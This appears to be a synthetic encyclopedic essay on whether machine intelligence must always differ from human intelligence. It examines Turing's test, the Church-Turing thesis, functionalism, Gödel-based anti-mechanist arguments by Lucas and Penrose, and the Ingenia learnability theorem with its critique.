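# Whether AI Will Always Differ from Human Intelligence, and What Follows if Software Can Match and Surpass It

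## The question and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do work that requires thought when people do it. Philosophers, mathematicians and scientists have argued since the first electronic computers about what such machines could eventually do. Some hold that machine intelligence will always differ in kind from human intelligence, so no amount of progress would close the gap. Others hold that human thinking is a physical process that computation can match and then exceed. The answer affects forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and therefore expectations about scientific research and economic growth.

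The word "differ" needs care because software can differ from people in how it works, how well it performs, or both, as chess programs do. According to its developers, the free chess program Stockfish is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, and its version 18 searches over 500 million positions a second on the fastest machines. APS News' *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2002) puts the rate at about three positions a second for Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The machines' lead has grown very large since 1997. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an unofficial online match in which an engine that began every game a knight short beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses.

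A machine can play a game very differently from people and still win. Showing that AI differs from human intelligence therefore doesn't by itself show that AI can't do what people do.

### Turing's proposal

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game that tests what machines can do. In the original version, an interrogator types questions to a man and a woman in a separate room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

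In Turing's imitation game, the interrogator may ask about any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness takes about 30 seconds to answer the last and gives 105,621, when the correct sum is 105,721. A machine built to pass for a person would have to be slow at sums and sometimes wrong, so the game rewards resemblance to people, which is not quite the same as ability.

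Turing saw this difficulty. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection very strong and replied only that it need trouble nobody if a machine does play the game well. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, passing the test would be good evidence of human-level intelligence, but failing it would not show its absence, because machines as smart as people, or smarter, might still be poor mimics. Turing was also asking about "imaginable" computers rather than those of his day, though he did predict that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

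In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block rejected the idea of judging intelligence by behaviour. He argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically, and would do so however they were questioned, even though only one of them was intelligent. Block's example was a machine that finds each reply by looking it up in an enormous stored list of sensible conversations. Most people feel that such a machine does not think, and they may well be right. But Block's conclusion is about what deserves the word "intelligent", since his machine is defined as conversing just as well as a system that does think.

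### Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

Turing used "machines" to mean digital computers. This restriction excludes less than it seems to, because of a result he had proved in 1936 about the Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a finite list of rules with unlimited memory and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes its memory as a tape of cells, each of which can hold one symbol from a finite alphabet. A scanner sits over one cell at a time and is always in one of finitely many states. It can write a symbol, erase a symbol, or move one cell left or right. A fixed table determines its action and its next state based only on its present state and the symbol in the cell.

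A table for adding one to a binary number is short. The machine starts at the rightmost digit. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011, which is eleven, the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 before them to a 1, leaving 1100, which is twelve.

Turing proved that a single machine of this type, the universal machine, can mimic any other if its tape holds the other machine's table in coded form. Ordinary computers can do the same until their memory runs out. In 1950 Turing concluded that asking whether any digital computer could play his imitation game well is the same as asking whether one particular computer could, given enough storage, enough speed and the right program.

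The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines an effective method as a finite set of exact instructions that produces its result in a finite number of steps, can be carried out by a person with pencil and paper, and requires no insight or ingenuity. Long division is an example. Nearly all logicians accept the thesis, although Turing thought that arguments for it must ultimately rest on intuition.

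Church's thesis covers only what a clerk can do by rote, but people often stretch it further. The philosopher John Searle wrote in 1992 that it follows trivially from the thesis that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. It doesn't follow, because whether brains work by anything like rote is part of the dispute between the two sides. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, took the thesis to define the most general kind of machine possible, but a machine need not work as a clerk does.

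The claim that would support simulating a brain is about physics. It holds that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis, after the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram. Nobody knows whether it is true. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a system obeying the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can start from computable conditions and then behave in a way that violates the thesis, but whether those starting conditions are physically possible remains open. The Church-Turing thesis thus leaves room for a brain that does something no computer could, though it is no evidence that brains do.

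### Computationalism and functionalism

Computationalism is the view that thinking is literally a form of computation, so the right program would think. Its supporters do not claim that the mind is a Turing machine in every detail, since brains have finite memory and may do many things at once, partly at random. They also need not claim that anyone could program a mind as one programs a laptop. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026) describes computationalism as a cluster of positions that together form the main paradigm in cognitive science. On the classical version, thinking consists of applying rules to sentence-like symbols. On the connectionist version, it happens in networks of simple units whose connections change with learning, and today's leading AI systems are artificial networks of this general type. A standing objection is that the view risks being empty, because a wall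 or a bucket of water also computes if computation is defined loosely enough. Defenders have replied with stricter accounts of computation, some of which require that a system manipulate representations, and others that its parts be organised in the right way to carry out a step-by-step procedure.

The claim that some artificial computation is thought is easily confused with the claim that all thought is computation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two as logically independent. Someone could therefore refute computationalism as a theory of human thought without ruling out that machines think in some other way.

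Functionalism is the theory that a mental state is a pain, a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in the whole system, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, a wish for the state to stop, and wincing or moaning. In people, some kind of nerve activity may play this role. On this theory, if a silicon state played the same role in an android, the android would be in pain. Philosophers call the idea that different physical states can realize the same mental state multiple realizability.

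Functionalism differs from behaviourism, which ties each mental state directly to dispositions to behave. A man who believes it is about to rain may still leave his umbrella at home because he likes being in the rain, so the belief alone doesn't determine what he does. Functionalism accounts for such cases by defining a mental state by its role, which includes its relations to other mental states. If functionalism is true, being made of silicon does not prevent a machine from having a mind. A machine might still do everything a person does even if functionalism is false, because the theory is about what minds are and doesn't limit what something without a mind could do.

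### Ability, method, and material and experience

A claim that machines differ in kind from people may concern ability (what a system can do), method (how it does it), or material and experience (what it is made of and whether it feels anything). Cognitive scientists draw a similar distinction, which Colombo traces to David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, between the problem a mental capacity solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical mechanism that carries out the procedure.

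Forecasts of AI capability are about what a system can reliably do, whatever goes on inside it, so only ability bears on them directly. If no machine could ever design a good experiment, a forecast that machines will take over research would be wrong, and we could conclude this without knowing how the machines work.

Method matters because it affects how much computation and energy a system needs and how reliable it is. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind talk of human-level AI, treats it as an empirical question whether human-like results require human-like processes. Even where they don't, a different process may need much more computation or energy. Deep Blue examined some 67 million positions for each one that Kasparov did, and Colombo notes that the brain remains far more energy-efficient than any artificial computing system. A different method can also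 fail in unexpected places. Kasparov, quoted in HackerNoon's *Machines That Play Post Deep Blue*, thought that his intuition and the computer's calculation led to the same result about "four times out of five". That was more a figure of speech than a measurement, but the cases where the results differ are the concern. According to APS News, he won their first match in 1996 by avoiding positions that gave the computer a concrete goal to calculate toward. Systems that learn from examples may likewise agree with people on their training distribution, the statistical pattern of the cases they learned from, but differ from them elsewhere.

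Human and AI methods can also overlap more than one would guess. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Yet *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) shows that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the activity inside its network. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games also contain features absent from human games. The researchers taught some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts to four leading grandmasters, who all then did better than their own baselines. Four players are a small sample, but if people can learn some of AlphaZero's method, it is hard to call the difference permanent.

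What a machine is made of and whether it has experiences matter to a forecast only if they change its behaviour. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that behaviour indistinguishable from a person's would not entail consciousness. But an unconscious machine that ran a laboratory as well as a person would speed up research just as much. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, therefore sets aside whether such a machine has a mind and measures its intelligence by behaviour. Whether it could suffer is a separate, morally important question.

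*Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning of catastrophe from AI, goes further. It argues that even if some feature of biological reasoning proved very hard to build, AI could do the same work in another way, as Deep Blue did in chess. That is possible, but chess has fixed rules and an exact definition of winning, and one game can't show that every task has a second, practical method. Critics who think people need feeling or embodiment to cope with new situations are also making a claim about ability, so they need to explain which tasks a machine without feeling or embodiment would fail.

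### Duplicating, matching and surpassing

Duplicating human thought means reproducing its inner workings, as whole brain emulation would by modelling a brain's causal processes in software. Matching it means getting equally good results by any method, and surpassing it means getting better ones.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people, doing the full range of human cognitive tasks at least as well as they do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, uses human cognitive capabilities as its reference point, while OpenAI's founding charter uses "most economically valuable work". According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from such differences in definition. One scoring framework it covers puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27 percent of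 AGI and GPT-5 at 57 percent. Both models are now out of date, but their uneven profiles, with serious weakness in long-term memory and strength elsewhere, illustrate how a system can match people in one respect long before it does in another.

The classic definition of a machine that surpasses people comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Chalmers). The current term is "superintelligence", which means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive task. A machine can surpass people without duplicating them, as Stockfish does in chess. An argument that software will never reproduce human thought therefore doesn't establish what software will be able to do, unless a further premise connects the two.

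### What "cannot" can mean

No Turing machine can, even in principle, determine for every Turing machine and every starting state whether that machine will eventually stop. Extra speed or memory does not help with this problem, known as the halting problem. This limit would distinguish people from computers only if people could solve the problem in full.

Other things are possible in principle but infeasible in practice. A truth table, for example, tests whether a logical formula is true for every combination of true and false values of its basic statements. The method is mechanical, but each added statement doubles the number of rows. A formula with 100 basic statements needs about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> rows, and a computer that checked a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years.

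Chess shows the risk of reading too much into such numbers. As a Lancaster University page on the Kasparov match observes, a machine could in principle work through every possible line of play because the game is finite, but the number of lines quickly becomes astronomical. Chess engines beat every human player without searching them all. An argument that a machine can't feasibly do a task has to rule out every method of doing it, and explain how a human brain manages the task with its own limited resources.

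In its weakest sense, "cannot" means only that a task is out of reach of present methods. APS News reports that after beating a chess computer in 1996, Kasparov called its intelligence inefficient and inflexible, the kind "that makes me think I have a few years left". His criticism may have been quite accurate about that machine, but it was a poor guide to the next one, which beat him about a year later. The claim that AI will permanently fall short requires a task to be impossible in principle, or infeasible in practice by any method.

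Different kinds of evidence bear on different claims. A mathematical proof could establish impossibility in principle, but only for systems that fit its assumptions, and it would distinguish people from machines only if the same limit did not apply to people. Philosophical arguments about meaning and consciousness might settle whether a successful machine really thinks, but they bear on forecasts only when they predict that machines will fail. Experiments that compare AI models with people measure present abilities and give clues about the methods each uses, but cannot by themselves show that a gap is permanent. A working emulation of a human brain would show that software can do what a brain does, whereas failure to build one might reflect only a lack of data or computing power. One clear success in the historical record refutes the claim that machines will never do a task, while a long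 run of failures leaves the question open. Economic and other quantitative models work out what would follow if software had certain abilities. Surveys of experts are informative about timing but cannot establish that those abilities are possible.

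## Arguments from Gödel's theorem that the mind is not a machine

The best-known attempt to prove that people can do something no computer can relies on two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The philosopher John Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose both used them to argue that the human mind is not a Turing machine. If they were right, human and computer abilities would differ in kind, at least in mathematics. Cheng (2019) reports in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* that most philosophers and logicians find the arguments unconvincing but agree less about what is wrong with them.

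### The incompleteness theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements, all precise enough for a computer to check any proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, is an example. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only truths. For every formal system, some Turing machine prints exactly that system's theorems, so a limit on formal systems also limits machines that print mathematical statements.

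Gödel's first theorem, as strengthened by the logician J. Barkley Rosser, is that for any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic, there is an arithmetical statement the system can neither prove nor disprove. The second theorem is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

Gödel's proof gives every formula a number, which turns statements about formulas into statements about numbers. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so "formula number n has a proof in system F" becomes a statement of arithmetic. The formula "Putting the number x into formula number x gives a statement that F cannot prove" also has a number, say 5,000. Replacing x with 5,000 gives "Putting the number 5,000 into formula number 5,000 gives a statement that F cannot prove". This statement is about itself. It is called the Gödel sentence of F, or G(F), and in effect it means "F cannot prove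 this sentence".

Suppose F did prove G(F). F could then verify that proof by calculation, and so would also prove that G(F) has a proof, which contradicts G(F). A consistent F therefore can't prove G(F), and since G(F) is the statement that F can't prove G(F), it is true. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true". If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G(F). So if F is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is the second theorem.

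A stronger system can prove some statements that a weaker one can't. Second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of numbers, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Second-order arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but third-order arithmetic can prove it, and so on.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas published his argument in 1961. In outline, following the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, it runs:

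1. If a mind is a Turing machine, the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system S.
2. S is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement whatever, and minds do not assert everything.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, S cannot prove G(S), so the machine cannot produce it.
4. A person who understands Gödel's proof can see that G(S) is true.
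5. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't, so the person's mind is not that machine.

An obvious reply is to add G(S) to the machine's axioms so that it can print the sentence, but this makes it a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Even a rule that adds infinitely many such sentences leaves another one out. Lucas thought people could always go one step further, by ingenuity and without a fixed rule.

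*On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) shows that if a person had a computable method for finding, for every consistent machine, a statement that the machine can't prove, the statements it produced would contradict one another. Because the method is computable, a machine could print all of these statements. If the list were consistent, the method would have to produce a statement for this machine that is not on the list, but every statement it produces is on the list. Lucas can avoid this contradiction only if human ingenuity is not computable, which is what he set out to show.

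Before Lucas, the logician Emil Post had considered the idea by 1924, but concluded only that "man cannot construct a machine which can do all the thinking he can". Krajewski identifies Turing's 1950 paper on the imitation game as the first to discuss it in print. Turing accepted that every particular machine has limits, but replied that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of them. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley later gave an example of such a limit, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, while other people would not, but this hardly shows that they have better minds.

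### Whether we can know that the system is consistent

Step 4 is the weakest. Gödel's proof shows only that G(S) is true if S is consistent, and S can prove that much itself. To outdo the machine, a person must also know that S is consistent. Lucas (2003) recalls in *The Gödelian Argument* that the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection when Lucas first put the argument to him. If we are S, the second theorem prevents us from proving S consistent by our own methods.

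Lucas answered that we can argue for a system's consistency from outside it. The logician Gerhard Gentzen, for example, proved Peano arithmetic consistent using a principle that Peano arithmetic lacks. But if S captures all of a person's reasoning, that person has no further principles from which to judge S. Lucas admitted that the outside principles may also be faulty. Bertrand Russell showed, for example, that Gottlob Frege's theory of sets was inconsistent.

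Lucas's other answer puts the burden on the mechanist, who claims that some machine models the mind, to say whether the proposed system can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent and could also prove that 2 and 2 make 5, so it doesn't model a mind. If it can't, it must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and so its Gödel sentence is true.

This works only if the mechanist knows whether the machine is consistent, and no general procedure can tell which machines are. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, added as an axiom. That system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and nobody knew whether it was true when Koellner wrote. Someone who could always recognise consistency could settle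 every conjecture of the same logical form. No Turing machine can do that, so anyone who assumes that people can has already assumed Lucas's conclusion.

### A machine that cannot identify its own program

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that we might be machines whose program we can't identify. Constructing G(S) requires a detailed understanding of S, and a system that matched a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand. Lucas replied that if he were a machine, he would have to be a particular one, and that it must be possible in principle to find out which. He added that if he couldn't understand a printout of the program, other mathematicians and computers could help.

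Gödel's theorem, however, limits what a system can prove with its own resources. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, notes that a system could learn of its own consistency from an outside source without contradiction. Refuting every program that a mechanist can name also does not rule out one that nobody has named.

Koellner describes theorems that make Benacerraf's point exact. They concern a theory called EAT, which adds to Peano arithmetic the notions of truth and of what an idealised human mind could prove. William Reinhardt showed that EAT is consistent with the claim that some Turing machine produces exactly the arithmetical statements that the ideal mind can prove. Timothy Carlson showed that EAT remains consistent if we add that the mind knows this. EAT rules out only the mind's knowing which machine it is. Since EAT includes every assumption that Lucas, and Penrose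 in his early work, made explicit, they would need further premises to conclude that the mind is not a machine.

### Penrose's later argument

Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) made a case similar to Lucas's. His *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains a new argument, which does not require anyone to inspect the machine's program. In Chalmers's summary, slightly simplified, it goes as follows:

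1. Suppose that a formal system F captures my reasoning, or in short, "I am F".
2. I know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound too.
3. I therefore know that G(F′), the Gödel sentence of F′, is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I am F, and I am reasoning from the assumption that I am F, so F′ can prove whatever I can now work out.
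6. F′ therefore both can and cannot prove G(F′). The supposition must be false, whatever system F is.

This shows at most that I can't know that I am F, because steps 2 and 3 assume I know it. Chalmers thought even this would threaten AI, since it would mean nobody could learn from studying the brain that human reasoning follows a particular formal system.

Step 2 is open to doubt because mathematicians make mistakes. Alfred Kempe's faulty 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood refuted it. Penrose replied that people can correct such errors, and that his argument concerns only conclusions they regard as "unassailable". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computer scientist Drew McDermott found that term too vague.

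Chalmers found a deeper problem, which is that certainty about one's own consistency leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. If a reasoner knows basic arithmetic, draws simple inferences and can tell what it believes, Gödel's technique produces a sentence H that means "I do not believe H". If the reasoner believed H, it would also believe that it believed H, which contradicts H, so its beliefs would be inconsistent. So if its beliefs are consistent, it does not believe H, and H is true. The reasoner can follow this argument. If it is also certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes that H is true. It then believes H, which makes its beliefs inconsistent.

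Penrose attributed the contradiction in his argument to the supposition "I am F". Chalmers derived a similar contradiction without that supposition, so the claim to know one's own soundness is the more likely source.

Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, found a related problem when reconstructing the argument line by line. The argument needs two principles about the ideal mind, that whatever it can prove is true and that it can prove whatever we establish in the course of the argument. John Myhill and Richard Montague had shown in the early 1960s that these principles are jointly inconsistent if they apply to statements about provability itself, as Penrose's argument requires. Stern tried introducing a separate notion of truth, and then restricting the sentences to which the principles apply, but the assumptions the argument needs were still inconsistent. Stern concluded that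 no consistent theory formalizes the argument in a straightforward way. This is a serious defect because the argument tries to refute "I am F" by deriving a contradiction from it, and the contradiction can't count against "I am F" if the other premises already produce one.

### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the weaker conclusion that either no machine can match the human mind even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical truths that the human mind can never prove, or both.

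Suppose that some machine prints exactly the arithmetical statements that an ideal human mind could prove, and that all of them are true. By the first incompleteness theorem, there is a true statement that the machine never prints. The ideal mind can't prove that statement, because it proves only what the machine prints, and can't disprove it, because the statement is true. Therefore, either no machine can match the ideal mind in arithmetic, or there are arithmetical statements that the ideal mind can neither prove nor disprove.

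Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact", and Koellner confirms that EAT proves it. Gödel also believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical truth is beyond human reason, but he didn't think he could prove either. He expected a proof that the mind is not a machine once logicians had resolved the paradoxes that arise when notions such as truth apply to themselves, as in the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true".

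Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, used a theory called DTK to examine Penrose's later argument. In DTK, truth and provability can apply to statements about truth and provability. The theory avoids paradox by treating sentences like the liar as indeterminate, neither true nor false. Koellner proved that Gödel's disjunction holds in DTK and that Penrose's argument is invalid there. He also proved that DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction, even when stronger principles about what the ideal mind can prove are added. He gave reasons to doubt that any plausible change to the theory of truth would help.

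*Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?* (Stern 2018) derives the conclusion that Penrose wanted from a different theory of truth, called KF. Every machine that follows classical logic will print "L or not L", where L is the liar sentence. In KF that statement is not true, so an ideal mind that proves only truths can't be any such machine. But KF itself proves "L or not L", which it also classes as untrue. Stern adds that KF proves "the mind is not a machine" but can't prove that this statement is true. The result therefore depends on an oddity of KF, and we learn little about minds from it.

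Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, defend the steps that Koellner rejects, but get only a partial result. If a formal system matched people in arithmetic, people could still know at least one truth outside arithmetic that the system couldn't derive. That truth would be stated in a language that adds notions such as truth and knowability to arithmetic, so it is remote from anything people need a machine to do. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, also accept that a machine might surpass the human mind in arithmetic, although people could then never know that the machine was consistent. They regard this as further evidence that minds and machines work differently, but a difference that lets the machine prove more does not limit its ability.

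### Penrose's claim about physics

Penrose went further than Lucas and drew conclusions about the brain. If mathematical understanding is not computable and the brain is a physical object, the brain must involve some physical process that no computer can properly simulate. Penrose thought such a process was likely only in the poorly understood area between quantum and classical physics. He later proposed that it takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

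Critics doubted each part of this proposal, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several of their objections. Stanley Klein argued that quantum effects would be hard to find in brain activity because the brain is too warm and its proteins can vibrate in too many ways. Penrose conceded that neurons fire in the classical way, which makes it hard for quantum effects to spread across the brain. Tim Maudlin doubted that the Gödel argument would support Penrose's physics even if it were sound. Chalmers thought readers who reject the Gödel argument have little other reason to believe physics is non-computable. He also asked why quantum processes should give rise to consciousness any more than computation does.

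None of this rules out such a process in the brain, since nobody has shown that a computer can simulate every physical system. If Penrose is right, no ordinary computer could fully simulate a brain, but engineers might still build another kind of device that used the same physics. Lucas, too, allowed that people might one day create "something of silicon with a mind of its own". He was arguing against explaining minds as Turing machines.

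### What a sound argument would imply for capability

A repaired version of one of these arguments would refute computationalism as an account of human mathematical thought and establish a permanent gap in ability, but the gap would be between an idealised mathematician and an idealised machine. The ideal mind in Koellner's analysis knows every truth of elementary logic, and most of these contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. Real people produce only finitely many statements, and a machine could print any finite list, as the philosopher David Boyer pointed out in 1983. Lucas replied that the issue is what a person could do in principle. This is a fair answer if the question is the nature of the mind, but forecasts are about what people and machines will actually do.

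The gap might also be very small. Lucas claimed only that the mind is "one respect better" than any given machine, because it can recognise the truth of a sentence that the machine can't prove. To show this for a large AI system, a person would have to turn the whole program into a formal system, establish that the formal system is consistent, and write out its Gödel sentence. Designing a drug or a bridge requires none of these steps. The theorems also allow machines to reason about systems other than their own. A program that uses the axioms of set theory can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, as a mathematician can.

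A forecast that AI will fall short in research therefore needs the further premise that useful discoveries depend on the supposed non-computable ability. Neither Gödel's theorems nor the arguments built on them supply it. Krajewski reports that in 1972 Gödel told the logician Hao Wang that a theorem-proving machine equal to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it empirically, but that they could never prove it was equal or that all its theorems about whole numbers were correct. They could still check any proof it wrote out from axioms they already accepted.

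## Arguments that human intelligence cannot be learned from data or modelled

Lucas and Penrose tried to show that no machine could equal the human mind even in principle. According to two more recent arguments, nobody could build a machine with human intelligence in practice, even if everything the mind does is computable. In one, the obstacle is that learning human behaviour from examples would take an astronomical amount of computing. In the other, it is that nobody can obtain the mathematical model the machine would need.

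### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that building human-like AI is infeasible. In its thought experiment, an engineer called Dr Ingenia tries to build such an AI from examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The proof also assumes computationalism for the sake of argument, so a program that behaves like people exists, and the question is whether Ingenia can find it in a reasonable time.

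Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They write situations and behaviours as strings of 0s and 1s, where n is the length of the string for a situation. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> is the smaller set that people might show in situation s. Given a supply of examples and a size limit K, Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) is in B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n).

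The fraction is the score that random guessing would get, so it is 5 percent if people might show 5 of 100 possible behaviours. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n<sup>d</sup> for some fixed d. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, only with a probability that meets the same condition. The requirement is deliberately weak, because if it is infeasible to beat chance even slightly, it must also be infeasible to build something that behaves much like a person.

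A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n<sup>2</sup>. For an input of length 100, n<sup>2</sup> is 10,000 steps, whereas a method whose time doubles with each added symbol, like the truth-table test, is infeasible. The Ingenia theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable, or more exactly NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. One such problem is satisfiability, which asks whether any row of a truth table makes a given formula true. Checking one row is quick, but nobody knows a fast way to find such a row for every formula. Most computer scientists believe that there isn't one, but this is unproven.

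The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs, each consisting of a string of n bits and a label of 0 or 1. We know in advance that either some fast program of size k or less predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size predicts more than a fraction 1/2 + 1/2<sup>m</sup> of them, where m is n raised to some fixed power between 0 and 1. If n is 10,000 and the power is one half, m is 100, so in the second case no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which case holds. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the cases are so far apart that it looks easy.

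Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give the method pairs from a Perfect-vs-Chance source, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, with K equal to k.
3. Run it many times and test each program it produces on fresh pairs.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

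If a perfect program exists, enough runs of Ingenia's method will almost certainly produce a program that beats a coin toss. If the source is of the other type, no program of the permitted size can pass the test. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human in loose tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, since anyone who could quickly learn the pieces and join them would have a fast method for the whole. In ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible*, van Rooij calls the pursuit of AGI "a fool's errand", and Guest adds that natural resources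 would run out long before anyone got close. They describe a gap in ability that would be permanent in practice but not in principle.

### The gap in the proof

The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, pointed out that the claim is about learning from human behaviour, but in step 2 of the proof Ingenia's method receives pairs from an arbitrary source, provided only that a fast program could generate them. A method might work well on human behaviour and fail on these pairs.

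The proof uses no fact about people, so every step would still hold if we replaced "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. We would then conclude that no one can feasibly train a program to label the photographs, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would also imply that a program cannot feasibly learn to tell dark images from bright ones, which is a trivial task.

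The proof does establish that no fast method can learn from every source of this type. Computer scientists have known roughly this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. For instance, cryptographers design hash functions to scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output, and a source that used one to produce its labels might be impossible to learn from. But a class of problems can be hard as a whole even if many of its members are easy. Satisfiability is hard in general, yet a fast method exists for all formulas in which each condition involves only two basic statements. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that might make it easier to learn, such as the rules of chess that people's moves follow.

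For the same reason, Guerzhoy rejects the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's work easier by supplying perfect data, but harder by requiring a method that works for every source.

The journal that published the theorem has since published Guerzhoy's reply, and van Rooij and colleagues appear not to have answered it in print. Guerzhoy does report that their paper and van Rooij's online comments suggest a defence, namely that the sources are not wholly arbitrary because a fast program must be able to generate them. This requirement hardly narrows the sources to human behaviour, since fast programs can generate endlessly many strings that no person would produce.

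A repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. It would also have to deal with inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learning method to prefer some patterns to others. No method is best for every problem, but a method can suit one type of problem very well, as the design of the network that learned ImageNet suits natural images. The proof would have to show that no possible bias suits human behaviour equally well.

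Someone might instead look for a part of human behaviour that can't be learned. People with pencil and paper can carry out complicated algorithms, perhaps including ones that scramble their input beyond recovery. But if the examples include the written working, a program may be able to learn the algorithm from it. If the examples leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, learning is impossible, but nobody would count that failure against a machine. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that he has shown it to be learnable.

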